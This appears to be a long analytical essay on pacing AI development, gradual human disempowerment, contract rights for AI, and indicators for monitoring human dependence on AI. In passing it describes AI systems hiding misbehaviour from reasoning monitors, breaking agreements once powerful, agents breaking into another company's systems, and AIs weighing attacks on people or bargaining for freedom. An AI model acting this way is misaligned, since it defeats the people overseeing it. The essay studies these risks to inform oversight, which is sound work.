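Companies can't hold each other to a limit unless they can measure it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing "common limits" partly on a model's loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). Developers would promise not to go beyond a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects major new capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.7. At that level, a model choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options, since *e*^0.7 is about 2.

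*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that the companies' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses are 0.8 and 0.6, so a rule that stops models whose average loss is below 0.7 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

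Cheating is harder to fix. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter. An auditor would catch that trick, but catching subtler ones would require experts to read the company's training code and data.

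A company could also obey the limit and progress by other means. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

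Meanwhile, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit barred them from using. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. A company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could quickly reach the level AI would have reached without the limit. In the two-company game, suppose the overhang lets a lone racer take 95 of the market instead of 80. The gain from cheating rises from 20 to 35, and the chance of another round must be at least 64 per cent to deter it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because it gains time and could start a standard that others improve.

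The companies have at least begun to publish figures on their models' capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Anthropic responded on 4 December by releasing its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which a complete system would have to make up for.

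Outsiders can't verify what a company won't reveal, but revealing it could speed up the race. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, and said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a compromise in which evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company, monitor key figures and report incidents. This works if rivals trust the evaluators, who would see things they could not publish.

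### What governments can add

Governments can impose the same limit on every company in their territory, which removes the fear of losing to a domestic rival. The United States has so far relied on promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, so it provides for audits but not fines. It also doesn't limit the pace of development, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety rules even while the company races its rivals.

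The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pausing advanced AI development and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use, and reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Either ban would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

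A national law doesn't end the race between countries, because no higher authority can inspect or fine them. In September President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information on AI's dangers. Condon reports that Trump, who considers the fears overblown, later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. Sharing information could eventually lead both governments to fear the same dangers, but a government that expects a modest loss will race even if the other expects a catastrophe.

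Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about what to do in the meantime. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

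In the game, a side that holds back while the other races loses 20 in every round, so it can pause alone briefly as a signal, but the losses would be ruinous if the pause continued. The signal's value depends on how quickly the other side could confirm the pause and respond. Because data centres are easier to count than ideas, the AI Futures Project's Plan A has both countries declare their computing hardware to help each confirm what the other is doing.

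On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased "and as human capabilities grow". The proposal comes close to making co-evolution a rule, though OpenAI would need to measure AI and human ability on the same scale.

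### Each firm gains and the profession loses

Even if the AI industry were well paced, employers would face their own dilemma. Suppose 100 law firms each save 10 by having AI draft the documents that junior lawyers used to learn on. Each firm that does this leaves the profession with fewer experienced lawyers later, which costs every firm 0.2. A firm that automates alone gains 9.8, but if all 100 automate, each saves 10 and loses 20, leaving it 10 worse off than if none had.

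No firm can solve this alone, because one that keeps training people bears the whole expense and gets a hundredth of the benefit. A professional body could require every trainee to do a set amount of work without AI, as aviation authorities require pilots to log hours. It could also tax firms that automate and pay those that train. Either measure would have to cover nearly all firms, or the exempt firms would take business from the rest.

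Human influence can shrink in the same way. When one company replaces 50 clerks, clerks in general can still win a strike, but they no longer can once most companies have done the same. No company decided to weaken clerks as a group.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, traces this process through the economy, culture and the state. It argues that people could lose their influence over all three even without any single transformative advance in AI, because each has less need to serve people as it comes to depend on them less.

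In the economy, AI replaces workers and then managers, so people's wages and decisions matter less to what firms produce. Money still circulates, but more of it goes toward what AI-run businesses need. In culture, AI comes to write much of what people read and to keep them company. Ideas used to spread only if people found them worth repeating. Some may now spread because AI systems repeat them or because they exploit human weaknesses. In government, officials delegate to AI until the state runs efficiently with little democratic participation. A government that raises its revenue from data centres rather than wages also has less reason to keep its citizens productive and content. Oil states are a partial precedent, though Norway, a settled democracy before it found oil, shows this outcome is not inevitable.

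Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and people who get their news from AI may not notice what they have lost. Voters who depend on state payments have less bargaining power with the government that pays them.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also notice what is happening and resist it. People organise, opponents organise against them, and countries take different paths, so humans are unlikely to lose power smoothly. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

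The events of 2026 support part of this. Consumers sued, legislators drafted a ban, and company heads asked for limits on their own products, all before AI had replaced most workers. But not all of this opposition aims to slow AI down, since the consumers' suit presses companies to go faster. Jedlička uses the "social singularity" of the title to warn of an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the AI arrives, much as rumours can bankrupt a sound bank. If students stop training as mathematicians because they expect AI to take the jobs, mathematics loses its experts whether or not the students were right.

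Kulveit had answered objections of this sort in a 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. When asked how people will keep their share of an automated economy, many reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When asked what will keep the state on people's side, they point to some other institution. Each answer moves the hard part of the problem to a part of society not under discussion, like the pea in a shell game. This reply is strong against anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but weaker against Jedlička, who argues that resistance would arise in many places at once.

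The disagreement seems to be mainly about timing. Workers can strike while employers need them, and protesters can change a policy while the police and army are human and might refuse orders. If people resist early, Jedlička is probably right that the path will change. But if each step is comfortable enough that they wait, they may lose the means to resist.

Another objection is that AI could increase ordinary people's influence, for example by giving everyone a capable lawyer and adviser. It could do so where one side now has no lawyer. But when both sides have AI lawyers, the side that can afford more computing power may still win, and the company that supplies the lawyers has influence over both. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for ways to strengthen human influence, along with international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new fundamental research. Employers can't supply most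 of that, so it is up to legislatures, and to voters while their votes still count.

### Could trade keep the peace between people and AI?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with long-term goals that people do not share would by default be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with people. People would want to switch the AI off before it could resist, and the AI, expecting this, would want to disable people first. Both would prefer peace, but neither could rely on the other to keep it.

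Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People and AI could then make a long series of small exchanges, and each side would lose future gains if it attacked. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one many countries give animals, would do little for peace. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI can suffer.

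Suppose an AI system has a 60 per cent chance of winning a conflict, values victory at 100 and gets nothing if it loses. Attacking is worth 60 to it. If it expects its owner to replace it within months, peace may be worth only 10. If it can own what it earns and trade for years, peace might be worth 80, and it does better by keeping to the rules. But once its chance of winning exceeds 80 per cent, peace must be worth more than 80 to deter it from attacking. People face a similar calculation, and their prospects worsen as the AI grows stronger.

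Trade can also keep the peace and still leave people without enough to live on. Comparative advantage ensures that they have something to sell, but the price may be too low, like the 10 cents a report in the earlier trading example. The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful. He argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that computing power will stay scarce and its owners will save it for the most valuable work. If an hour of an AI instance's time could earn $500 designing drugs, using six minutes of it to write a report would forgo $50, so a person could charge nearly that much for the report. Either price is possible, depending on how many instances companies build, since each new data centre lowers what the next hour can earn. Workers would do best if computing power stayed expensive, but most of the industry is trying to make it cheaper.

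People could live on rents and dividends instead of wages, if AI systems respected human property as the law would require. But property rights for AI would let it accumulate wealth. If AI systems began with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and their holdings grew by 20 per cent a year while people's grew by 5 per cent, they would own more than people after about 34 years without breaking any laws. The bargain might therefore prevent a war but still lead to gradual human disempowerment.

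### Can either side keep a promise?

A contract also needs parties who will still exist when its obligations fall due. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, retrain it, or replace it within months. If one copy signs, it is unclear whether the agreement binds the other copies or their successors. Lawmakers solved a similar problem for corporations by registering them, so that a firm still owes its debts after every employee has left. They could register an AI lineage too, but that wouldn't ensure that the next model is disposed to keep the last one's promises.

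People would also need to judge whether an AI system meant what it agreed to. Pachocki expects the next models to be more aware of when developers are testing them, and the main methods of auditing alignment to work less well. A system could keep its agreements until it became powerful and then break them. Requiring it to deposit property that it would forfeit for cheating would deter small breaches, but no deposit would deter a system that expected to take everything.

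AI systems would have as much reason as people to doubt that the other side would keep a bargain. A legislature can repeal a right, and a developer can edit the weights of an AI system that complains. Courts can enforce a bargain only while the state is stronger than both sides. A bargain would therefore be most secure before AI could threaten anyone, which is when people would see the least need for one.

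TechSpot reported in December 2026 that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called protecting AI welfare "very dangerous", arguing that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. Contract rights don't require such training. But they work by giving an AI system a future that it would defend, which is close to what worries Suleyman, and they would give it the money to do so. Salib and Goldstein would reply that their proposal is for systems that already have goals worth defending. The case for contract rights is much weaker for today's models, which companies can still correct and withdraw.

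### How one failure feeds the others

A faster race between developers leaves law firms, schools and parliaments less time to adapt. A professional body might need five years to agree on how to train people without AI, and several generations of models would come out in that time. Racing companies also have more reason to let AI do their research, which leaves fewer people who understand how the newest models were developed.

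When people lose skills, every attempt to slow the race becomes weaker. The auditors the six companies have promised to hire would have to read training code and spot disguised tricks. If too few people learn to do that, the auditors will rely on AI to check AI. Restraint also weakens when people lose influence. Pressure from lawmakers was one reason the companies discussed a slowdown in 2026, and lawmakers respond to voters partly because they need them.

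The race would also undermine any bargain with AI. A company that replaces its models every few months to keep up can't offer any one model years of trade. An AI system that wanted more freedom could look for the company or country most afraid of losing and offer to help it get ahead in exchange. Once AI systems held property, they or their partners might go to court to block a pause that cost them money.

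The same problem would make Altman's proposed limit hard to maintain. The limit caps AI's capability relative to people's, so it rises as people improve. If people became less capable by delegating too much, the limit would have to fall, and companies would have to withdraw systems that their customers could no longer manage without.

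## How could anyone tell whether the path is still cooperative?

Altman's proposed limit would rise and fall with human ability, so someone would have to measure that ability regularly. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down, or to keep a profession's skills in practice, needs the same information. The things worth tracking are what AI can do, what people can do without it, how much each depends on the other, and whether people can still take back what they have delegated.

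METR's time horizons measure AI ability, and the OECD's tests of pupils and adults measure part of unaided human ability. Governments have begun to measure AI too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, draws on two years of the institute's own tests of leading models. The most detailed regular source on people's dependence on AI is the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its AI model, Claude. There seems to be no regular measure of how much AI depends on people, or of whether people could reverse their decisions to delegate.

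| What to watch | Existing measure | Who publishes it, and how often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ability | Time horizons | METR, as new models appear | Untidy work without checkable answers |
| Unaided human ability | PISA and the Survey of Adult Skills | The OECD, every three or four years for pupils and about once a decade for adults | Professional skills, and whether AI caused a change |
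| People's dependence on AI | Economic Index | Anthropic, three times in the first half of 2026 | What users could do without Claude, and everyone who uses something else |
| AI's dependence on people | No regular measure | Nobody | Everything |
| Whether people can take work back | No regular measure | Nobody | Everything |

### How often people hand over whole tasks

The Economic Index sorts conversations by how much of the work the user does. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as "automation" if the user just gives an instruction, such as to translate a document, or asks for work and then requests changes. It counts most other conversations as "augmentation", where the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check something or asks for an explanation.

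PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that in November 2025, people worked alongside the model (augmentation) in 52 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service, and handed it the whole task (automation) in 45 per cent. PPC Land reports that the augmentation share had barely changed by February 2026, at 53 per cent.

The latest Index report, from June 2026, also rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming, averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in Anthropic's chat service and its office tool, Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork, while the median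 Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

Delegation can increase overall while the rate within each product stays the same. Suppose people hand over the whole task in 45 per cent of chats and 80 per cent of agent sessions. If agents' share of all use rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the overall rate rises from 48.5 to 62.5 per cent, but someone who tracked only chats would see no change.

The figures for businesses are harder to interpret. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 per cent of business uses of its API, the connection through which companies build Claude into their own software. By February 2026 automation in the API data had fallen sharply. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the Index classifies workflows. Anthropic (2026) explains in its March report that Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, which the Index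 labels as separate tasks. The fall is therefore poor evidence that businesses took work back from Claude.

For the June report, Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. 68 per cent of them said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and don't rule out an erosion of skills. The sample is also unusual, since about 30 per cent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. The March report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and succeeded more often than newer users, but the data left out anyone who had tried Claude and given up.

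Anthropic is measuring its own product here, largely by using that product. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) says it generates such measures by asking Claude questions about the transcripts. The company benefits if the results make Claude look useful and safe, and Claude may miss the same faults when it grades a conversation as when it takes part in one. But outsiders can't do this work unless a company lets them study its transcripts.

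### Conversations that could leave people worse off

Anthropic has also published less flattering results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

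Suppose someone describes a quarrel and asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude says yes after hearing only one side, the user may come to believe something false. If Claude adds that the user must leave, its values may replace the user's. And if Claude writes a break-up message that the user sends unchanged, the user may do something they didn't really want to do. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such distortions. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

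| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

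About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with the user seemingly unable to get through the day without Claude. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm, through distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users, for instance, sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it.

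Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes in grading. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a person's, a standard that counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". If Claude wrongly gave a severe grade for beliefs to one harmless conversation in 2,600, those errors would make up half of the cases it graded severe for beliefs. Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, though, because few people return to a conversation to say they regret it.

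The team graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, even within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but people may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or better models may have left users with fewer ordinary failures to report.

The study does not count every lost skill as disempowerment. By its definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off. That is reasonable, but it means people could lose much of their professional skill without affecting these figures.

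### How much involvement workers want

Usage data show what people delegate, which may differ from what they want to delegate. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on computers. The workers rated each task on a "Human Agency Scale". At H1 the AI agent handles the task alone, at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts rated how much human involvement each task required.

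H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2 per cent. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5 per cent of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9 per cent, and workers wanted less involvement than the experts did on the remaining tasks, about a quarter.

The answers may not show what workers wanted, because workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who chose H3 may have been judging AI's limits rather than expressing a wish. When Shao and colleagues asked how much workers would like AI to do a task completely, the answers were positive for 46.1 per cent of tasks. A new survey could ask how involved people would want to be even if AI did the job perfectly well alone.

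The answers also date from January to May 2025, when AI agents were far weaker. The experts named mathematicians as one of only two occupations that mostly required continuous human involvement, and AI has since solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. The workers' wishes may be less out of date than the experts' ratings. Researchers could repeat the survey and compare it with usage to see whether people were delegating by choice. At the time of the original survey, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of Claude's use.

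### Testing the same people with and without AI

None of these sources shows what happens to a worker's unaided ability as AI improves, but a paired test would. For example, an insurance company could test the same 100 claims assessors each year on one set of claims with their usual AI assistant and on an equally hard set without it.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with AI | 80 | 90 |
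| Average score without AI | 60 | 54 |
| Difference | 20 | 36 |

The company's output data would show only the improvement from 80 to 90. The unaided scores show that the assessors have lost a tenth of what they could do alone, and that the company now depends much more on the assistant.

The company might not care, because if the assistant works on 99 days out of 100, the average score over all days still rises from 79.8 to 89.6. The loss matters more if every insurer's assistant fails on the same day, or if the assistant makes mistakes that only a skilled assessor would notice. An employer has little reason to pay for a test that mostly warns of such problems, so a regulator or professional body may have to pay for it.

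To find out whether AI caused the decline, the testers need a comparison group. If similar assessors who don't use AI fell from 60 to 56, AI could account for only 2 of the 6 points, and even that might be chance. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, then with 100 people in each group the margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 280 people in each group.

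The assistant should also take the test alone. If it scores 90 too, the assessors add nothing measurable on ordinary claims. The testers could then plant errors in the assistant's work and count how many the assessors catch, since catching errors may be the main reason to keep the assessors.

Researchers can also test the AI for signs that it encourages dependence. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) works towards a measure of "cognitive atrophy", based on whether a chatbot takes over thinking and emotional work that users could do themselves. Such a test could be run on every new model before release, long before any effect showed up in people.

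### Can people tell which systems help them?

In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, competition stops favouring helpful AI if people are too bad at recognising it, or if AI can recover too well without people. Researchers could test both conditions.

For the first, they could randomly assign two assistants to several hundred people and see which one leaves its users better off after three months. New users would then try both and choose one to keep. If 70 out of 100 chose the better assistant, their targeting accuracy would be 0.70. In the earlier worked example, selection stopped favouring any help for people when accuracy fell below about 0.83. That figure came from invented values, so a year-to-year decline in accuracy would be more informative than its distance from 0.83.

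The existing evidence isn't encouraging. For all three kinds of distortion, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, but not when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Asking users for ratings a month later might therefore reveal some harms, though not those they never discover.

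These ratings compare different conversations, not two answers to the same question, and people in distress may rate any sympathetic reply highly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, software that chooses between answers on people's behalf, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and had the model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random.

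### How long could AI run without people?

To test the second condition, an operator could shut down a small, isolated group of servers and count how many AI instances the staff restore in a day. The operator would then repeat the exercise with AI agents and no human help. If the staff restore 1,000 instances and the agents restore 150, the ratio of AI to human restoration capacity is 0.15. In the worked example, helping people stopped being worthwhile for an AI lineage once this ratio reached about 0.23.

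A one-day drill would miss much of AI's dependence on people. Agents that can restart software may still need someone to replace a burnt-out transformer, deliver new chips or pay the electricity bill. Operators would have to estimate separately whether a data centre could run without people for a month or a year.

No company appears to have published such a ratio. The nearest evidence concerns AI agents gaining access to computers without permission. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The ability to break into systems would help an AI lineage find new places to run, but it doesn't show that agents could keep a data centre working.

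### Can people still take work back?

An organisation may be entitled to cancel its AI contract but have no one left who can do the work. To find out, a benefits office, for example, might spend one week a year processing some of its claims by hand or with another supplier's AI, and record the delays and mistakes. It would also learn whether it could still retrieve its own records and reverse the AI's earlier decisions.

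Checking what AI agents produce can quickly become impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Few companies use AI this heavily, so Anthropic may be an early case rather than a typical one.

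Staff with too much to read can check a sample, but samples often miss rare errors. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 documents and a person reads 100 at random, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Companies like these may still employ enough experienced people to take the work back from AI today. If they keep hiring fewer beginners, they could lose that ability as experienced staff retire, even without layoffs. Staff ages and hiring records could show how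 common this is, which interviews with a vendor's customers can't.

### How the measurements could mislead

Any of these measures could lose its value once money depends on it. If a regulator rewarded companies for a high augmentation share, a company could require users to approve every step. A task that once took one prompt would take 13, without the user thinking any harder. AI systems can adapt to measurement too. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Outside testers can make this harder by keeping their questions secret and changing them often.

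Human data also arrive slowly. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly a thousandfold in the three years between two PISA rounds. The Economic Index arrives faster, but Anthropic has had to change its methods as people moved from chat to agents. Its June report sampled continuously, while earlier ones sampled a single week. A change of method can look like a change in behaviour unless the publisher runs the old and new methods side by side at least once.

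People who don't use AI are becoming harder to find, and those who remain may differ from everyone else in age, work or attitude. Researchers can create a temporary comparison group by randomly delaying some people's access to a new tool, as the trial at 19 universities did, but the people who wait can still use a chatbot at home. Old exams offer another baseline. A university that kept its 2019 exam questions and the students' answers could set the same questions today and have the same examiners mark both sets of answers without knowing the year.

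Nobody has agreed how large a decline should prompt action. If officials choose the threshold after seeing the results, anyone who would lose money can argue that the decline is too small to matter. If they choose it beforehand, they will sometimes act on chance results. With tests in 20 occupations and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Requiring a second test to confirm the first would reduce this to about 5 per cent. The second test should follow within weeks, because employers may have replaced the AI system by the next year.

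### Five indicators and when to act on them

A small set of indicators could cover most of what the existing measures miss. The levels in this table are proposals for debate, since no research has established which levels are dangerous.

| Indicator | Result that should prompt action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test of the same workers, with and without AI | Unaided scores fall at least 5 points further than in the comparison group | Schedule regular work without AI and protect trainees' practice |
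| Share of planted AI errors that reviewers catch | The share falls by a tenth or more | Give reviewers less to check and postpone wider use |
| Share of people who choose the assistant that helps them more | The share falls two rounds in a row, or drops below half on any subject | Stop training models on immediate ratings for that subject, and pay for independent tests of later effects |
| AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's | The ratio passes 0.1, or doubles in a year | Require human approval for copying weights, obtaining computing power and restarting systems |
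| Drill in taking work back | The organisation can't resume essential work within an agreed time | Delegate no more of that work until it passes |

The right response depends on the combination of results. If scores rise both with and without AI, an employer can expand its use of AI with some confidence. If unaided scores fall in a skill that nobody needs any more, such as navigating by the stars, the loss may be acceptable. But people need to keep the skills they use to judge AI's work, even if they seldom do that work themselves. If unaided scores hold steady but the organisation fails its drill, more training won't help, because the problem lies in its contracts, records or staff numbers.

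Independent bodies should run the tests, with access to company data and the power to publish results that a company dislikes. Professional regulators could begin with medicine, aviation and auditing, where people already accept examinations and undetected mistakes do serious harm. The 0.1 ratio would matter most to the companies and governments that control data centres, and they should agree how to respond before anyone knows the result.

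The testers could repeat the quicker tests each time the longest time horizon doubles, rather than on fixed dates. At METR's current estimate, that would mean about three rounds a year, and fewer if AI progress slowed.
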